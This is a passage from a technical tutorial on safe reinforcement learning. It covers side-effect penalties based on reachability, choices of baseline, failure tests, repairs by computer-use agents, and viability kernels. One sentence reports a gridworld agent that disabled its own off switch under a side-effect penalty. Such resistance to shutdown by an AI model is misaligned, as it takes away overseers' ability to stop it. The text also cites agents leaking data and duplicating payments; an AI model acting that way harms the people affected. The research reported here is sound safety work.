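| Both tests (SafeMDP) | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| Safety test only | Soon got stuck with no safe path to its next target |
| Return test only | Crossed the crater's edge and later attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

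The return test had no effect on its own because the transition model treated the ground as flat, so every place seemed to have a way back. Only the safety test included the slopes.

Turchetta and colleagues aimed for safety at each iteration in this experiment, not over the whole run, and they note that Moldovan and Abbeel did the same. Small risks add up under such a rule. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that can save time by cutting through a crowd, with a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys it. A rule that requires a 98% chance of return from each trip would allow the shortcut every time, but the robot has only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred such trips.

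### Omelettes, vases and sushi

The rover changes little on Mars except its own position. Other agents change their surroundings, and a rule that they must always be able to undo those changes can be a bad one. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that a robot cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. If it must always be able to restore the starting state, in which the eggs are whole, it can never make the omelette, however large the reward.

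The rule is also all or nothing. Once the robot has broken one vase, it can no longer return to the starting state, so the rule gives it no reason to avoid breaking the next hundred. People also cause irreversible changes. When a diner eats a piece of sushi, the starting state can no longer be reached, so a robot that must preserve that state has a reason to take the sushi away before the diner eats it.

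Krakovna and colleagues therefore use a penalty instead of a constraint. The agent's reward at each step becomes

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $s'$ is a baseline state for comparison, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The reward for an omelette can then outweigh the penalty for the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through a vase cannot outweigh the penalty for the vase.

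Their measures of deviation start from the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$:

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x; y)}\right].$$

Here $N_\pi(x; y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor that makes distant states count as less reachable. When $\gamma_r = 1$ (undiscounted reachability), $R(x; y)$ is the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching $y$ from $x$.

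Unreachability measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline state:

$$d_{UR}(s; s') = 1 - R(s; s').$$

Relative reachability is the average loss of access to all states, compared with the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{y \in S} \max\big(R(s'; y) - R(s; y),\, 0\big).$$

For example, a robot might be in a room with two vases, A and B, that it can break but not mend. If we ignore the robot's position, there are only four states. The baseline is the state with both vases intact, and all four states are reachable from it.

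| Current state | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A broken | 2 (A broken, both broken) | 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| B broken | 2 (B broken, both broken) | 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Both broken | 1 (both broken) | 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Unreachability is at its maximum after one vase is broken, while relative reachability rises with each further vase, but by less each time. With $n$ vases there are $2^n$ states, and breaking $k$ vases leaves $2^{n-k}$ of them reachable, so relative reachability equals $1 - 2^{-k}$. The first broken vase adds 0.5 and the tenth about 0.001, so the measure distinguishes one broken vase from a hundred but hardly distinguishes ten from a hundred.

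The scores also depend on how the analyst describes the room. If the state records only how many vases are intact, there are three states instead of four. One broken vase then scores 1/3 and two score 2/3, so each broken vase adds the same amount.

### Choosing the baseline

Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. The starting-state baseline is the state the agent started in. This baseline causes the problem with the diner, which they reproduce in a gridworld called Sushi. A conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal, and the agent can knock the dish off the belt without losing time.

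The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. Under this baseline, the agent gains nothing by stopping the diner from eating the sushi, because the diner would have eaten it anyway. But the baseline can create another problem, called offsetting. In the Vase world, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so rescuing it counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to reduce its penalty.

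The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing in the last step only. With this baseline, the agent is penalized once for each change, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by reversing it later. To catch delayed damage, such as that from putting a vase on the belt, the method simulates the agent staying idle from both the actual state and the baseline, and compares the two futures.

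In the third environment, Box, the agent has to push a box out of its way. If it takes the short route, it pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route leaves the box movable. After either push, the agent can't return to the exact starting state, because it ends up on the other side of the box.

The table shows which combinations led to the desired behaviour. It covers only the discounted measures. Relative reachability counts only losses of access, as in the formula above.

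| Baseline | Measure | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Starting state | Relative reachability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction | Unreachability | Yes | No | No |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | Yes |

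Unreachability with the starting-state baseline did well in Sushi only because its penalty has no influence there. The agent cannot return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum. Undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline also succeeded in all three worlds. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so without discounting it incurs no penalty for the agent to offset.

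These results are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase, where 1 is the best score, so those two worlds mainly test whether a penalty makes a harmless agent harmful. A penalty prevented damage only in Box, where the agent without one scored 0. Krakovna and colleagues also chose the weight $\beta$ for each case using a score that reflects the designer's true preferences, which an analyst in a real project would not have. In a fourth world, relative reachability with the inaction baseline led the agent to disable its own off switch when the measure counted only losses of access.

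Doing nothing can also be a dangerous baseline. If a self-driving car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that under the stepwise baseline, the car would not be penalized for spilling coffee inside, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that people sometimes want offsetting. Suppose a robot opens the door to go shopping, and wind through the open door will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door and receives no credit for closing the door behind it.

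Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest a compromise in which the agent plans several steps at once and compares the result with doing nothing over the same period. The agent then has a reason to close the door, but no reason to undo changes it made long ago. Undoing those could hurt people who have come to rely on them. This seems sensible for doors, but the penalty would not cover damage that appears after the period ends.

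### From a measure to a failure set

A measure gives each state a number, but a state is either in the failure set or not. The analyst has to choose a cutoff $c$ and define

$$F_c = \{s : d(s; s') > c\}.$$

In the room with two vases, a cutoff of 0.6 on relative reachability counts only breaking both vases as a failure, while a cutoff of 0.4 also counts breaking one. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer either cutoff. The classification also depends on what the state records. If it records only the number of intact vases, breaking one scores 0.33, so a cutoff of 0.4 allows it.

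A designer who uses a penalty still has to make this choice. Lindner and colleagues explain that a penalty weight corresponds to an implied constraint, so a designer who picks a weight also sets an unstated limit. They warn that if the designer lowers the weight in steps, the agent may go straight from doing nothing to doing damage.

The best baseline for a penalty is also not the best one for a cutoff, because penalties add up over a run while a cutoff applies to each state separately. Suppose a robot breaks the two vases one after the other and the analyst uses the stepwise baseline. The first vase scores 0.5, and the second scores only 0.25 because the comparison state already has a broken vase. Neither step exceeds a cutoff of 0.6, although breaking both vases scores 0.75 against the starting state.

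If the agent is the only source of change, the starting state is the better baseline because $F_c$ is then a fixed set. Otherwise, the inaction baseline with undiscounted relative reachability is a reasonable choice, but the state must include what would have happened without the agent. For example, a room with a broken vase is a failure if the agent broke the vase, but not if the vase would have fallen anyway.

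A cutoff also brings back the omelette problem. Breaking two eggs gives the same numbers as breaking two vases, so a cutoff that counts one as a failure also counts the other, and no reward can outweigh entering the failure set. The analyst can leave eggs out of the count or, as Krakovna and colleagues suggest, give more weight to the states that people value. Either way, someone again has to write a list, this time of the changes that matter. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant without such a list, where the controller is penalized for the mass of its waste. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste.

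Reachability is a good way to check a list of losses, but it does not replace the list. An analyst can compute which states a policy makes unreachable and look among them for losses that nobody listed. This works only for small models or a selection of states, because the exact measure compares every pair of states, and a model with a million states has a trillion pairs.

### Damage that the agent can repair

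Under undiscounted reachability, any change that the agent could completely reverse scores zero, even if the agent never reverses it. A private folder left open to everyone may therefore score zero. If a failure set contains that state, however, reaching it counts as a failure even if the agent later closes the folder.

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels every state of a computer as harmful or safe and studies how well an agent can get from a harmful state back to a safe one. Its benchmark, BackBench, has 50 scenarios on a Linux desktop, each of which starts after an agent has done some harm. In one, the agent has posted confidential employee data in a company's public chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. A good recovery is to delete the message, check who still has access, post the file in the right channel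 and tell the people affected.

One study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone and with help from a small model trained on 1,130 human comparisons of repair plans. The small model picked the best of ten plans. People preferred the repairs made with its help about 67% of the time. This figure measures preference, not how often the repairs removed the damage. People also disagreed about what a good repair is. Two people rating the same pair of plans agreed only slightly more often than chance.

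BackBench defines "safe" more weakly than a failure set does. A state counts as safe once the agent has reduced the harm as far as possible, and Li and colleagues accept that some harm is irreversible. For example, deleting the chat message does not make anyone forget what it said. Every BackBench run starts in $F$, so its risk is 1 however good the repair is.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for undoing an action exactly. The agent or its system must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A folder that was open for a minute can meet all three conditions if nobody looked inside.

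Going back to the starting state can itself do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edit but also erased what a colleague had written since. Deleting a database table that the agent had created could also erase a row that someone else had added to it. A measure that compares the result only with the starting state would show a perfect repair in both cases.

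Trying to recover from an error can also make things worse. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) let actions such as payments go through but withheld the confirmation from the agent. When the agent retried without checking the outcome, it duplicated an action in 53% of trials. The main study used two small open-weight models, but the duplicates came mostly from services that could not recognise a repeated request, so a stronger model that retried without checking would also duplicate actions.

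An analyst can handle repairs by recording in the state any effect that remains afterwards. If an action meets Waghmare and Sufi's conditions and harms nobody before it is reversed, the state between the action and its reversal can stay out of $F$, and the reward can include a penalty for the inconvenience. If an effect would remain, the state needs a variable that records it and never resets, such as whether an outsider has read a message. $F$ then contains every state in which that variable is true, so deleting the message does not take the agent out of $F$.

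Nested failure sets, one for each severity class, also give the agent credit for a quick repair. Posting the message can count as a minor failure, and a colleague reading it can count as a major one. Suppose a colleague reads the message with probability 0.1 in each minute it stays up. An agent that deletes it after three minutes has a 27% risk of the major failure, and one that takes half an hour has a 96% risk.

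## Choosing state variables and a time step, and writing the failure test

After deciding what counts as damage, the analyst writes a test that classifies every state as failed or safe. Eisele and colleagues remark that failure states are "typically easy to define". That is true of their test problem, a pole hinged to a cart, where the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to determine whether a state is a failure.

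A short formula works only if the state shows the damage, the past does not matter beyond what the state records, and the agent can measure the relevant variables. If any of these conditions fails, the analysis usually runs without an error but gives the wrong risk.

### Damage that leaves no trace in the state

Suppose the delivery drone's state consists of its position and velocity. A drone that cracks a rotor on a branch and flies on may have the same position and velocity a second later as one that missed the branch. When the state omits such damage, the number of failures in a log typically changes with how often someone samples it. As with the leaked chat message, the fix is to add a variable that records the damage and never resets.

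Sometimes a state variable only seems to show the damage. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it down, and they point out that a closed gripper does not confirm a secure grasp. If a dropped cup counts as damage, the state must include the cup's position as well as the fingers' position.

### Failure that depends on the past

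Some failure rules depend on behavior over a period of time. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle whose average speed exceeds a limit within a set period. A car travelling at 20 m/s may or may not be breaking such a rule, depending on its earlier speeds, so $F$ cannot be defined as a set of speeds.

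Adding the missing history to the state fixes this, but it can make the state much larger. If the rule covers the last minute and the model takes ten steps per second, the state needs the last 600 speeds, because the oldest one drops out at every step. A running average that gives older speeds less and less weight needs only one extra variable, but it changes the rule slightly. If the limit applies between two fixed cameras, the state only needs the time since passing the first camera, because the distance between them is known.

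Wear causes a different problem because the failure test ("the gear is broken") can be correct, but the chance of reaching failure depends on past use. Suppose a gear always breaks on its 1,000th heavy lift. The logs contain one failure per 1,000 heavy lifts, so a model without a lift counter has a failure probability of 0.001 on every heavy lift.

| Gear | Lifts ahead | Risk in the model | Actual risk |
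|---|---|---|---|
| New | 500 | 39% | 0% |
| 900 lifts old | 100 | 9.5% | 100% |

To check for this fault, the analyst can group visits to the same state by what happened before them. If the groups' failure rates differ by more than chance would explain, the state is missing a variable, in this case the number of lifts so far.

Prashant and Easwaran label whole or partial trajectories as safe (1) or unsafe (−1), then estimate how likely a trajectory through each state is to be unsafe. This method is useful when nobody knows which variable is missing from the state. But the estimate depends on the policy that produced the trajectories, so it is closer to a risk than to a failure label, and a new policy requires a new estimate. When the analyst can name the missing variable, adding it to the state is better.

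### Variables that the sensors do not reveal

The failure set describes the true state of the world, but the agent has only measurements of it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) illustrates this gap with a task in which a robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must lift the pan before the wax gets hotter than 72°C. The failure test is a single bound on temperature, which an ordinary colour camera does not measure.

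The team trained two safety filters, which override the robot's planned action when they predict a failure. The filter with both a colour and an infrared camera lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. The filter with only the colour camera failed to lift it 85% of the time.

Ordinary accuracy would have given little warning of this. Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect overheating from each camera's images, and scored it in three ways:

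| Score | Colour | Infrared |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.870 | 0.969 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.626 | 0.983 |
| Normalised mutual information | 0.221 | 0.801 |

When failures are rare, a classifier can be accurate by always answering "safe". Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on safe cases and the accuracy on failures, so that classifier would get only 0.5. Normalised mutual information is the share of the uncertainty about the label that the image removes:

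$$\frac{I(Y; X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)},$$

where $Y$ is the failure label, $X$ is the image and $H$ is entropy. The figures in the table are estimates of a lower bound on this share.

A sensor can also reveal a failure clearly, but only after it has happened. In a second task, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that may be empty or full of rice, and failure means spilling more than five grains. The colour camera removes about 96% of the uncertainty about whether rice has spilled, but it cannot show whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the model with only this camera gave a spill a probability below 20% for over half of the action sequences that caused one. When the model also had a touch sensor on the robot's finger, it did this for only one sequence. An analyst should check that the sensors reveal both the failure and the variables that lead to it.

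The obvious fix is to add the missing sensor. If the final robot cannot carry one, Kim and colleagues found that using it only during training still helps. For failures that the robot cannot foresee, they adjusted its caution according to how accurate the model's predictions were. Both methods improved safety but made the robot more conservative.

Noise is a milder form of the same problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) separates the true state $x$ from the observed state $\hat{x} = x + v$, where $v$ is random sensor noise, and requires $x$ to stay safe. If the drone's distance sensor has a standard error of 5 cm and all distances are equally likely beforehand, a reading of 30 cm leaves a 16% chance that the drone is within the 25 cm limit. The chance falls to one in a thousand at a reading of about 40 cm.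 This buffer of about 15 cm belongs in the agent's own checks and not in $F$, because otherwise a better sensor would change the definition of failure.

### Where the agent ends

The state should include both the robot's body and its surroundings. In reinforcement learning, the agent is the part that chooses actions, and the environment is everything else, including the robot's body. Engineers usually exclude the body from the environment. Gao and colleagues, for example, define the body as the robot's physical structure and mechanisms, and the environment as the objects, surfaces and other actors around it. An analyst who confuses the two definitions of environment may include every nearby tree in the state but omit the robot's rotors.

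A failure test based on distance should account for anything the robot carries. If a parcel hangs 30 cm below a drone's centre, and the test only requires that centre to stay at least 25 cm from obstacles, the parcel can hit a branch while the drone still passes the test. The analyst should measure from the outline of the drone and its load, and update that outline when the drone drops the parcel.

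The choice of whose damage to include in $F$ can also change what the robot does in an emergency. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh et al., 2026) trained a humanoid robot to keep every part of its body away from a person, represented by boxes. The robot steadies itself after a light push, but after a strong one it gives up its balance and falls away from the person. This works because the robot's own fall is not a failure in that test. If it were, every outcome of a strong push would be a failure, and falling toward the person would count the same as falling away. An analyst who wants to count damage to both the person and the robot can use nested failure sets.

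### Merged states

Many models merge similar states to keep their number manageable. Suppose the analyst divides a room into cells 1 m wide, and a robot must stay at least 25 cm from the wall. In the cells along the wall, a quarter of the positions are failures. Labeling these cells safe hides those failures, while labeling them failures rules out the three quarters of their space that is safe. Merging also breaks the Markov assumption, because what happens next depends on where in the cell the robot is, which in turn depends on where it came from.

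Neural networks also merge states, but less visibly. A world model (a learned simulator) compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers called a latent, and may drop information that matters for safety. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures the effect of this merging. It groups similar latents and actions into cells and defines "overlap" as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

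They prove that the overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions that a filter with one decision per cell can refuse while accepting no unsafe transition in the data. Such a filter has to refuse every cell that contains an unsafe transition, so it also refuses all the safe transitions in those cells. Refusing only those cells achieves the minimum.

Mootz and colleagues ran their test on a simulated ball in a maze with a randomly placed block. The block appeared in the camera images but not in the measurements of the ball's position and velocity. An action counted as unsafe if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. The table compares the world model's latent with that of a separate network trained only on safety labels. The last three rows are for trained classifiers, which can make different decisions within a cell. Mootz and colleagues set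 both to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

| Measure | World model's latent | Separate safety latent |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, all causes | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, caused by the block | 15.3% | 2.9% |

The overall error rates are nearly the same, so they do not show that the first filter barely responds to the block. The team tested this more directly with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, with an action that was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The world model's latent put both scenes of every pair in the same cell. An analyst can build such pairs for any variable that the failure test uses.

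The overlap is useful only for comparing models with the same number of cells. For the separate network it was 52–54% with 50 cells and 37% with 200. With one transition in each cell it would be zero, however bad the latent. Splitting a mixed cell along the missing variable repairs it, but a second network can help with this only if the measurements contain information about that variable.

### The time step

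An MDP represents the state only at each time step. Senczyszyn and colleagues allow their drone to fly at 15 m/s and require it to stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles. With a 0.1 s time step, a drone flying at that speed moves 1.5 m between checks, six times the required separation.

Suppose the drone flies straight past a trunk 30 cm thick, passing 10 cm from its surface. The drone is too close for about 0.62 m of its path, so checks 1.5 m apart miss the breach 58% of the time. Rerunning the same flights with a shorter time step reveals the problem, because the measured failure rate rises.

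There are several ways to fix this:

- **Shorten the step.** With 60 steps per second, the drone moves 0.25 m per step. A straight flight past this trunk then goes unnoticed only if it breaks the limit by less than about 2 cm. But a one-minute flight now has 3,600 steps instead of 600, and the analyst has to convert everything that is defined per step. A discount factor of 0.99, for example, becomes about 0.9983.
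- **Widen the test.** At any moment, the drone is within 0.05 s of a check, and so within 0.75 m of a place where the model checked it. If every check finds it at least 1 m from all trees, it cannot have come closer than 0.25 m in between. This rules out gaps of less than 2 m between trees. A limit of $0.25 + 0.05v$ metres, where $v$ is the speed in m/s, is less wasteful if the speed changes little between checks. At 2 m/s it is only 0.35 m.
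- **Record what happened during the step.** The simulator runs in small steps, and the next state includes the smallest distance since the last check.

Mootz and colleagues use the last method. Each action in their maze lasts five simulator steps, and the next state records whether the ball touched anything during those steps. Their earlier labels had missed contacts within the five steps. They had already trained all their networks on those labels, but they evaluated the networks on corrected ones.

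Recording is usually the best choice in a simulator because it changes neither the definition of failure nor how often the agent acts. On real hardware, there may be no measurements between checks, so the analyst needs a shorter step or a wider test. Hardware also adds delay, and Gao and colleagues note that the robot and its surroundings keep changing while it senses and computes. At 15 m/s, a 50 ms delay means the drone is 0.75 m from its last measured position.

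### Forms of the failure test

The analyst can now write the test itself. The table lists the common forms, with illustrative limits for the delivery drone.

| Form | What counts as failure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on single variables | Speed above 15 m/s | Cannot link two variables |
| Linear inequalities | Distance to the tree ahead less than 0.2 s times the speed | Fits curved limits badly |
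| Obstacles | Position inside a box around a tree | Wrong if the obstacle moves |
| Margin function | Distance to the nearest tree minus 0.25 m is zero or less | Size depends on the choice of units |
| Reward threshold | Reward for a step below −50 | Changes when someone edits the reward |
| Transition label | Touching the ground at more than 1 m/s | Needs an extra variable to become a set of states |
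| Trajectory label | Average speed over the flight above 10 m/s | Does not show when the failure happened |

**Bounds.** In the CartPole problem of Eisele and colleagues, the state is the cart's position $x$, the pole's angle $\theta$ and their velocities. The failure set is

$$F = \{(x, \dot{x}, \theta, \dot{\theta}) : |x| > 4.8 \text{ or } |\theta| > 0.42\},$$

with the angle in radians, so the pole fails at about 24 degrees from upright. The agent has to reach $x = 4.1$, so it does best by rushing toward the end of the track and braking late. The velocities do not appear in the test, so a cart at 4.7 that is speeding outward is a safe state, like the robot in cell 4 of the walkway. The backward calculation from $F$ will find such states.

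Bounds on state variables are often proxies for damage. Eisele and colleagues also test a simulated two-legged walker, which fails if its height leaves the range 0.8 to 1.2 or its torso tilts by more than 0.9 radians. A height below the lower limit is a reasonable sign of a fall. The upper limit counts a high jump as a failure, though the jump may do no damage, and reduces the reward the walker can earn.

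**Linear inequalities.** Goodall allows safe regions of the form $Ax \le b$, a list of linear inequalities describing a polytope, which is a shape with flat sides. Bounds are the special case in which each inequality contains one variable. An inequality can also combine two variables. For the cart, $x + 0.5\dot{x} \le 4.8$ rules out states where it would pass the right-hand end within half a second at its current speed.

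It is better to leave stopping distances to the backward calculation than to build them into $F$ with such rules, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. Suppose the cart can slow down by 2 units of speed per second. At speed 1 it needs 0.25 units of track to stop, and the rule reserves 0.5. At speed 4 it needs 4 units, and the rule reserves only 2. The rule is therefore too strict at low speed and too lax at high speed, and it would need rewriting if the brakes changed.

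Goodall also lets the analyst cut obstacles out of the safe region, so the region can have holes and separate parts. Cutting out a simple shape around an obstacle excludes some safe space. If the drone must stay outside a circle around a tree trunk, and the analyst cuts out the square that encloses the circle, 21% of the square is safe. A bigger risk is that the obstacle moves, in which case its position has to be a state variable rather than a constant in the failure test.

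**Margin functions.** A margin function $\ell(s)$ is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it, so it also indicates how close a safe state is to failure. To combine several tests, the analyst takes the smallest margin if any one violation is a failure, and the largest if only all of them together are. For CartPole, this gives

$$\ell(s) = \min(4.8 - |x|,\; 0.42 - |\theta|).$$

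(This puts the exact limits in $F$, which the original test does not, but that hardly matters for continuous variables.)

The sign of the margin is reliable, but its size depends on the units. At $x = 4.1$ and $\theta = 0.3$, the two terms are 0.7 and 0.12, so the angle seems more urgent. Dividing each term by its limit gives 0.15 and 0.29 for the same state, so the position seems more urgent. A learner that uses the size of the margin may behave differently under two versions of the same failure set. A margin in metres also does not measure the time left before failure. A drone one metre from the limit and heading for a tree at 15 m/s has 67 ms left, while a drone hovering at the same distance can stay there until its battery runs out.

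Kim and colleagues use negative numbers for failure, while Zhang and colleagues use a "harm function" $h$ that is positive in failure and grows with severity. Anyone who combines code from the two has to flip the sign of one.

When failure is unavoidable, Zhang and colleagues choose actions that keep the peak of $h$ over the trajectory as low as possible. A yes-or-no test could not guide that choice, because every available action would fail it. But the peak does not reflect how long the harm lasts, so a robot that leans on someone for ten seconds has the same peak harm as one that leans equally hard for one second.

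**Reward thresholds.** Hans and colleagues count a reward below −1 as a failure in their gas turbine. This saves work if the reward already reflects the damage, but changing the reward then also changes $F$. Suppose a fall gives a reward of −100 and the threshold is −50. If an engineer divides all rewards by 10 to make learning more stable, the fall gives −10 and no longer counts as a failure. A large bonus in the same step as the damage can also keep the reward above the threshold.

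Sometimes a transition causes damage that the next state doesn't show. A drone that lands gently and one that drops from 5 m may both end up at rest on the ground. The analyst can label the transition as a failure, or add the impact speed to the next state and test that. The second option is usually better, because the backward calculation works on sets of states.

A transition label can cover more than actual failure, so its definition is worth checking. In the maze experiment, an action is also labelled unsafe if the ball hits something while braking afterwards. The label combines actual failure with being unable to avoid it by braking. A controller that could also steer might avoid some of those collisions, so using the label as $F$ would overstate the damage.

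### Learning the test from human judgements

Some kinds of damage are easier to recognise than to define. For example, passengers can tell when a car drives too aggressively, but few could write a formula for it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) learn a cost function from judgements of whole trajectories. For each pair of trajectories, a judge picks the better one and labels each as safe or unsafe.

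Their method, PbCRL, builds on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. If $\hat{C}(\tau)$ is the learned total cost of trajectory $\tau$, the model's probability that a judge prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is

$$\Pr(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\hat{C}(\tau_2) - \hat{C}(\tau_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Training also pushes the cost of safe trajectories below zero and the cost of unsafe trajectories above zero. The agent then maximises its reward while keeping its average learned cost at or below zero.

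The standard model can rank and label every trajectory correctly and still get the average cost wrong. Suppose nine trajectories have a true cost of 10 and one has a true cost of 150, with a limit of 20 on the average. The true average is 24, which is over the limit. A model that assigns −0.4 to each of the nine safe trajectories and 3 to the unsafe one labels them all correctly, but its average is −0.06, so the policy appears to be within the limit.

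Li and colleagues add a "dead zone", which trains the model to score unsafe trajectories above a positive number $\delta$ rather than just above zero. In the example, if this raises the unsafe trajectory from 3 to 4, the average becomes 0.04 and the violation becomes visible. They also reward the model for spreading out its costs, which gives the agent a clearer learning signal.

The PbCRL experiments used simulated robots that navigate around obstacles. Each collision had a cost of 1, and each episode lasted 1,000 steps. Each method that learned its costs had 20,000 queries. PbCRL used 18,000 before policy training and 2,000 during it. The table gives the true average cost of the final policies and, in brackets, the share of trajectories that the learned model labelled correctly. RLSF is an earlier method that learns a yes-or-no cost.

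| Task | Limit | Agent given the true costs | PbCRL | Standard Bradley–Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 18.5 (87%) | 27.0 (85%) | 8.2 (83%) |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 34.9 (86%) | 41.9 (84%) | 20.1 (80%) |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 37.5 (80%) | 50.8 (82%) | 4.3 (73%) |

Among the methods that learned their costs, PbCRL came closest to the limit without exceeding it. RLSF's policy was so cautious that it earned a return of only 5.8 on Goal, against 23.4 for PbCRL. Label accuracy did not reliably predict these results. On Button, the standard model labelled more trajectories correctly than PbCRL, but its policy exceeded the limit by 27%. An analyst who learns a failure test from data should therefore check the resulting policy's behaviour as well as the test's label accuracy.

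In these navigation tests, a program, not people, produced the judgements from the true costs. The trajectories for the first 18,000 queries came from an agent trained with PPO-Lag, which had access to the true costs. An analyst who needs to learn the costs would not have such an agent. People would also need about 167 hours to make the 20,000 comparisons if each took 30 seconds.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes judgements without errors, but real judges make mistakes and disagree, as the people who compared repair plans for BackBench did. Errors matter most when failures are rare. If 2% of trajectories are unsafe and judges mislabel 5% of all trajectories, about 72% of the "unsafe" labels are wrong. Having several people check each "unsafe" label would remove many of these errors, and this is practical because there are few such labels.

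PbCRL learns a limit on average cost, so it does not produce a failure set either. Its policy for Goal still collides about 18 times per episode. To get a failure set, the analyst can ask judges to mark the moment when each run goes wrong and train a classifier on individual states. This classifier is safest when used alongside the formulas rather than in place of them. If a state counts as a failure when either the formula or the classifier marks it, classifier errors can add false failures but cannot remove a collision from $F$.

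## Finding the states from which failure cannot be avoided

Once the analyst has written the failure test, the simplest safety rule is to forbid any action that leads straight into $F$, but this rule can act too late. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h, one metre from the curb, where hitting the curb counts as failure. The car is already irrecoverable, like the robot in cell 4 of the walkway. If the brakes can slow it at 8 m/s², it needs about 31 m to stop, so the driver had to start braking at least 30 m earlier.

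The rule cannot help at that point because every available action breaks it. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) explains that a constraint to stay outside $F$ at each step can eventually become impossible to satisfy. Looking further ahead helps, but *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) points out that nobody knows beforehand how far ahead is enough. Checking one second ahead would reveal no problem until the car was about 18 m from the curb, which is also too late. The analyst can avoid guessing by calculating in advance which safe states are irrecoverable.

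### The viability kernel

In this section, "viable" has its strict sense: some policy avoids failure forever, with certainty. (The next section relaxes this to a limit on risk.) The viability kernel $K$ is the set of all such states. In terms of the risk $\rho^\pi(s)$,

$$K = \{s \in S \setminus F : \rho^\pi(s) = 0 \text{ for some policy } \pi\}.$$

Heim and colleagues use an equivalent definition that does not refer to the future. The kernel is the largest set of safe states in which every state has an action that keeps the system inside the set. Smaller sets can also meet this condition. On the factory walkway, cell 1 alone does, because the robot can stay there, and so do cells 1 and 2 together. Cells 1 to 3 are the largest such set, because no action in cell 4 keeps the robot out of cell 5.

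Control engineers often describe the same division by the states from which failure is unavoidable. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) defines the kernel as the complement of the backward reachable set of $F$. This set contains only the states from which the system *must* reach $F$, though its name can suggest all those from which it *can*. Deleting every state from which the robot can reach the drop would delete the whole walkway, since the robot can walk to the drop from any cell.

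When failures do not end the run, *Viability of Future Actions* lets the kernel include a failure state if the agent can leave it at once and never fail again. The definition above excludes all failure states. Letting the run continue after a failure does not make any additional safe states viable, because a trajectory that has entered $F$ has already failed.

### The algorithm

For a finite MDP, the analyst can find the kernel by elimination:

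1. Start with all the safe states.
2. Delete every state that has no action certain to keep the agent inside the current set.
3. Repeat step 2 on the smaller set until a round deletes nothing.

In symbols, $K_0 = S \setminus F$ and

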